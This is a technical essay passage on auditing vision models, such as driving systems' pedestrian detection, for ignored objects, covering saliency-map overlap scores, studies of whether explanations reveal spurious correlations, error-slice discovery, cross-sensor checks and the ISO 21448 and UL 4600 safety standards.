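The car brakes for a pedestrian on a dry road by day or night, and on a wet road by day. On a wet road at night, the score is 0.08 with or without the pedestrian. An engineer who started with a dry road by day and changed only the road surface or only the time of day would miss this.

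Testing every combination of feature values becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Ten features with four possible values each give 1,048,576 combinations. Running 300 tests on each, to bound its failure rate at about 1%, would take more than 300 million tests. Even that would leave gaps, because features such as distance and brightness vary continuously.

A few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values. If every scene also contains a pedestrian, the set would reveal the fault on wet roads at night. But it could miss a fault that appears only when the road is wet, it is dark and the pedestrian has an umbrella.

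Random sampling doesn't solve this either. The 3/n limit holds for any number of features, but it applies to the average failure rate over all the scenes the engineer samples from. If one pedestrian encounter in 500 happens on a wet road at night, a network that fails all of these has an overall failure rate of only 0.2% and would pass 300 random tests about 55% of the time. A single test on a wet road at night would expose the fault, but only if someone thought to run it.

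## Deciding what the model should attend to, and finding omissions nobody listed

Auditing a whole driving system requires a standard for when the system should attend to cones, hand signals and loose dogs as well as pedestrians, but every source of such standards leaves something out.

### Where the standard comes from

Annotated regions are the easiest source to use. Annotators draw boxes or outlines around objects, and the engineer checks whether the model responds to them. But a box only records where an object is. Annotators mark a pedestrian behind a fence the same way as one stepping off the kerb, and they don't mark objects that aren't on the list of classes.

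A model may also be right to use something outside the annotated region. A dermatologist reviewing a skin-cancer classifier found it interesting that some of its saliency maps highlighted skin beyond the outlined lesion, because cancerous cells can lie outside the pigmented area.

Human gaze captures things that annotators wouldn't think to mark, such as a glance down an empty side street. But drivers also look at billboards, notice some hazards out of the corner of their eye, and sometimes look straight at a cyclist without registering them. If a driver missed a hazard, the gaze record will miss it too. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) warns that training a model on marks from people of varying expertise can steer it towards features an expert would disregard. And a car with cameras on all sides can respond to several things at once, so it doesn't need to copy the order in which a person looks at them.

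Expert rules, such as traffic laws, specify what the car should do, so an engineer can test whether it follows them without a saliency map. The rules don't cover every situation, and they can conflict, as Waymo's did when making room for a school bus took priority over staying stopped for it. A model may also be right to break a rule, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen tree.

Hazard analysis starts from a harm, such as hitting a child, and works backwards to the conditions that could lead to it. This can add a ball between parked cars to the list of things the model should attend to, even though no law mentions balls. The method depends on the imagination of the people doing it, and on someone acting on the result. Uber's training course covered jaywalkers, but its software made no allowance for them. A model may rightly ignore a listed cue if it has better information,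 such as when another sensor shows nobody behind the parked car.

### Scoring the overlap

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, compare saliency maps with annotated regions automatically. Let $G$ be the set of pixels people marked and $S$ the set the saliency map marks. They calculate three scores:

$$\text{ground truth coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}$$

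Suppose a pedestrian's box contains 4,000 pixels, the saliency map marks 5,000, and 400 pixels are in both. Ground truth coverage is 10%, saliency coverage is 8% and IoU is about 5%. Ground truth coverage is the most useful for finding omissions, because it measures how much of the pedestrian the map marks.

Combining the scores with whether the prediction was correct gives eight patterns:

| What the map marks | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
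|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same region as people | Human aligned | Confuser |
| Only part of that region | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| That region and its surroundings | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Mostly something else | Sufficient context | Distractor |

An engineer looking for omissions could review the bottom row first, because it includes correct predictions that a list of errors would miss. If the car brakes for a red light while someone is crossing, the decision is right even if the network ignores the person. Low overlap would flag that frame for review, and the engineer could then run a paired-scene test with the light changed to green.

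The dermatologist spent 30 minutes with the tool, saw how often the classifier relied on surrounding skin or other objects in the picture, and said, "I would discard the model." A machine learning researcher used it on beer reviews and found incomplete or incorrect annotations that earlier work had missed. Low overlap can therefore result from a fault in the annotations rather than in the model. Each case study had only one user, and neither compared the queue with a simpler way of choosing what to review.

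Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their scores inherit the saliency method's errors. If a map fails to highlight a pedestrian the network used, someone wastes time checking a good frame. But if Grad-CAM highlights a pedestrian the network ignores, the frame drops to the bottom of the queue and perhaps nobody looks at it.

The cut-off that turns a map into a set of pixels also matters. For LIME, the researchers count the five image segments that raise the score most, however small their effect. Methods that mark smooth, continuous regions often get higher scores than those that mark scattered pixels, so changing the method can reorder the queue even when the network stays the same.

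Looking at one frame at a time can also hide a pattern. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a method that summarises saliency maps by meaningful image segment across many images. The method detected shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. A similar summary for street scenes might show that wheelchairs score close to zero wherever they appear, provided the segmentation software recognises them.

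### Do implausible maps point to errors?

A queue based on saliency maps is useful only if it finds errors that signals that are easier to compute miss. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on X-rays. They trained a DenseNet and a vision transformer on images from one American hospital, then checked 303,768 decisions by each network on images from that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

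Their score, anatomical enrichment, measures how strongly a map concentrates on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image the chest region covers}}$$

If the chest region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map, $E$ is 1.5. They compared $E$ with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the decision threshold. The table shows how often each measure ranked a correct DenseNet decision above a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

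| Hospital | Reported findings: enrichment | Reported findings: confidence | Unreported findings: enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 48% | 65% | 35% |
| Stanford | 49% | 61% | 30% |
| Hanoi | 62% | 69% | 22% |

The errors in the last column are missed findings, the closest equivalent to a missed pedestrian, and for these the score does worse than chance. In Hanoi, a missed finding had a more chest-centred map than a correct negative in about 78% of pairs. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these as near misses, in which the network had strong evidence that fell just short of the threshold. A reviewer who started with the least plausible maps would tend to reach the missed findings after the correct negatives. Ranking by confidence did much better, ordering 70% to 84% of these pairs correctly.

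Adding enrichment to an error detector calibrated at the training hospital improved its ranking by at most about one percentage point. Recalibrating with labels from the new hospital helped with missed findings, by 2 to 5 points in three of the four combinations of network and outside site. But an engineer with those labels could also use them to reset the thresholds, which Chapagai and colleagues think would be a better use.

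The chest is a very loose standard, since almost every finding lies inside it. Overlap with the outline of the finding might work better, but usually nobody has drawn that outline when a network misses something at a new hospital.

### Faults the reader hasn't thought of

Overlap scores need someone to mark the relevant region first. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied faults that someone reading the explanation doesn't know to look for. Their networks relied on something irrelevant, so the study tested whether explanations reveal unwanted reliance, not omissions.

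They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. To create a fault, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then added the same artifact to images that the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the artifact's class, they called the network faulty. They called a network normal only if less than 10% switched for every artifact and class.

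They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was saliency maps, made with the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The second was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept the user defines with example images. The third was a ranking of training images by their influence on a prediction.

For the saliency maps, they measured structural similarity, where 1 means identical. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

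| Maps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and normal networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

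The first row shows that the maps mark the tag if the reader knows to use a tagged image. The second row represents a reader who sees only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert this reader. The Guided Backpropagation figure supports this, since the two networks' maps look much alike. For the other methods, the maps differed considerably, but a reader with only one network has nothing to compare its map with, and the difference wouldn't necessarily suggest a tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

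TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not the blur. Testing other concepts gave no hint that anything was wrong. The ranking of training images could expose an artifact only if the user started from a test image that contained it.

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a network for deployment. Without a warning about possible artifacts, the median rating for faulty networks was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. With a warning, only the TCAV group's median fell to 2.

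### How far this carries over to omissions

Unlike a tag, an ignored wheelchair produces no bright spot in a saliency map for a reader to question. But an engineer can write a fairly long list of road users and test every one without suspecting any in particular. Artifacts are harder to list because they can be almost anything, including a faint blur.

The two faults can also occur together, as in the digit networks that learned to use an added pixel and neglected the digit's shape. If a saliency map highlights the tag, that is therefore a good reason to check whether the network still responds to the bones.

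The false alarms in the third row are more directly relevant to omissions. The normal networks almost never changed their answer because of the tag, yet their maps still marked it. On the dog photographs, the maps' similarity to a map of the tag alone was even higher, between 0.73 and 0.81. This is the same kind of error as the bright null block in BlockMNIST, and it could hide the fact that a model is ignoring a pedestrian.

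Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found a similar problem with five saliency methods. They trained some networks on pictures in which a watermark was more common on dogs than on cats, and others on pictures in which it was equally common on both. The first group used the watermark, since their performance dropped sharply when it no longer went with the label. But both groups' saliency maps gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while the network's training group explained only 2% to 3%.

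They then reversed the colour encoding, giving dark pixels high values and bright pixels low ones, and retrained the networks. The pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged, but in these two groups Integrated Gradients now gave the watermark less importance than it gave the same area without the watermark. This fits the problem with black baselines. In a street scene, a pedestrian's coat could look important or unimportant depending on how the software encodes brightness.

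### The reply: a program can find what people miss

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the conclusion that explanations don't reveal unknown faults. They object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't compare different kinds of explanation. They replaced the human reader with a classifier that predicts from one explanation whether it came from a faulty network.

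For each artifact, the experiment used 100 faulty and 100 normal networks trained on simple pictures of shapes. The classifier learned from 70 of each and was tested on the other 30 of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With Integrated Gradients maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and almost always on the other. It did better than guessing even with maps for images that had no artifact and belonged to an unrelated class, although a person would see nothing suspicious in those maps.

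So the maps contain information about the fault. But the classifier needed thousands of explanations from networks with that fault, so the fault was unknown only to an imagined human reader. To use this method for wheelchairs, an engineer would have to train many networks that ignore wheelchairs and many that don't. An engineer who had thought of doing that could instead test directly whether the network brakes for a wheelchair.

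### What people notice in practice

People often learn more from a model's answers than from its saliency maps. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They firmly rejected networks with mislabelled training data or a randomized top layer, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. When a network relied on the background, most noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong place, but some still recommended the network.

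This suggests that omissions will be hard to find. A network that ignores wheelchairs can give the right answer in every scene without one, so a tester would see nothing wrong with its predictions in those scenes.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people to work out which features a network used. People who only compared pictures with the network's predictions did better than those given concept-based explanations, and about as well as those given counterfactuals. In experiments described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately with a map that contained no information about it than with no map.

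Some evidence points the other way. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) reports that nine graduate students were better at finding planted artifacts in film reviews when they used a method that combined influential training examples with influential features. The study was small and limited to text, but it suggests that showing people where a model learned something may help more than a heat map alone.

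### Starting from the errors

An engineer who can't guess what a network ignores can collect its failures and look for what they have in common. *HiBug2* (2025) calls this error slice discovery. Early methods turned each image into a list of numbers and grouped failures with similar numbers. A person or a captioning program then described each group.

An object detector may make a mistake because of something outside the object. *VISLIX* (2025) therefore groups missed and false detections using features of both the object and its surroundings. For example, it could group missed pedestrians who were standing beside parked vans, even if the pedestrians looked quite different from one another.

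*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with written hypotheses, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", which a language model generates, some from general knowledge and others from descriptions of the dataset. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a hypothesis, and the software checks whether errors become more common as the score rises.

To test the method, the researchers ran four detectors on more than 12,000 photographs, and three experts sorted the errors into 21 groups. The method reached a precision of 0.73 among its top ten results, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method. But the researchers replaced every prediction outside the experts' groups with the correct answer, so the benchmark measures how well a method recovers errors that people have already identified.

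A hypothesis can also pass their main check by chance. It passes if errors rise steeply enough in any one stretch of the scores, and a stretch may contain only about five objects. Suppose five bicycles score 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, and the detector misses only the last. The fitted slope is 10, far above the required 0.2. Confirming each hypothesis on new images would guard against this.

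Newer methods aim for more specific groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports that its groups consist mostly of examples of a single known failure. It favors small, uniform groups because a broad group can combine several faults that need different repairs.

A group of errors can mislead people even when its members clearly belong together. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people groups of photographs in which a model had missed an object. The participants wrote hypotheses about when the model fails, which the researchers checked against new photographs. Two grouping methods led to more correct hypotheses than a random selection of errors did. But a hypothesis that matched more of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct, and different people often drew different conclusions from the same group.

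A condition can be present in most of a model's failures just because it is common in the data. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians, and 15 of those 20 were at night. If 750 of the 1,000 pedestrians were at night, the detector missed 2% of pedestrians at night and 2% by day, so misses were no more likely at night. An engineer needs the successes as well as the failures to calculate these rates.

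Error grouping also works only on errors that someone has recorded. It can't find a ball that nobody labelled, or a pedestrian the network ignored while the car was braking for something else.

### When sensors or models disagree

Comparing two sensors can reveal missed objects without any labels. If the lidar software reports a person-sized object where the camera software reports nothing, at least one of them is wrong. People then need to review only the disagreements. An engineer can also compare a detector's outputs across frames, since a pedestrian who appears in one frame, vanishes in the next and then reappears was probably there throughout.

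The overlap between two detectors also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose the camera finds 900 pedestrians, the lidar finds 800, and 760 are on both lists, with no false detections. The camera alone found 140 and the lidar alone found 40. If the two make their mistakes independently, the expected number missed by both is

$$\frac{140 \times 40}{760} \approx 7$$

However, their mistakes usually aren't independent. Neither sensor can detect a child behind an SUV. If there were 50 such children, the three counts would stay the same and the estimate would still be 7.

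Two networks trained on the same labels can miss the same things. If the labels never included people in wheelchairs, both networks may miss them, and comparing the networks won't reveal the omission. A sensor that works on a different principle, or software that reports any solid obstacle without classifying it, is more likely to expose the gap. It will also raise false alarms, for example over steam or reflections, so each disagreement may not be a real omission and needs review. Comparing detectors also won't reveal cases where both find a pedestrian but the planner ignores that person.

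### What the safety standards ask

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers systems that cause harm even though nothing in them is broken, such as a braking network that works as built but ignores wheelchair users. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous situations, show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low, and keep watching for new hazards once the vehicles are on the road.

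UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. Its long lists of hazards and pitfalls can also help developers decide what the model should attend to. Because no list is complete, the standard requires developers to monitor whether the assumptions in their safety case hold in use. A company could, for example, count how often lidar detects a person the camera software missed, and investigate if the number rises.

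Neither standard requires saliency maps, but both give developers considerable freedom to choose their methods. A company could therefore use a map to investigate a known failure or to decide what to test next. If it offered maps that showed no problems as evidence that no unknown omissions remained, it would have to explain why those maps would have looked different if the network had ignored someone.
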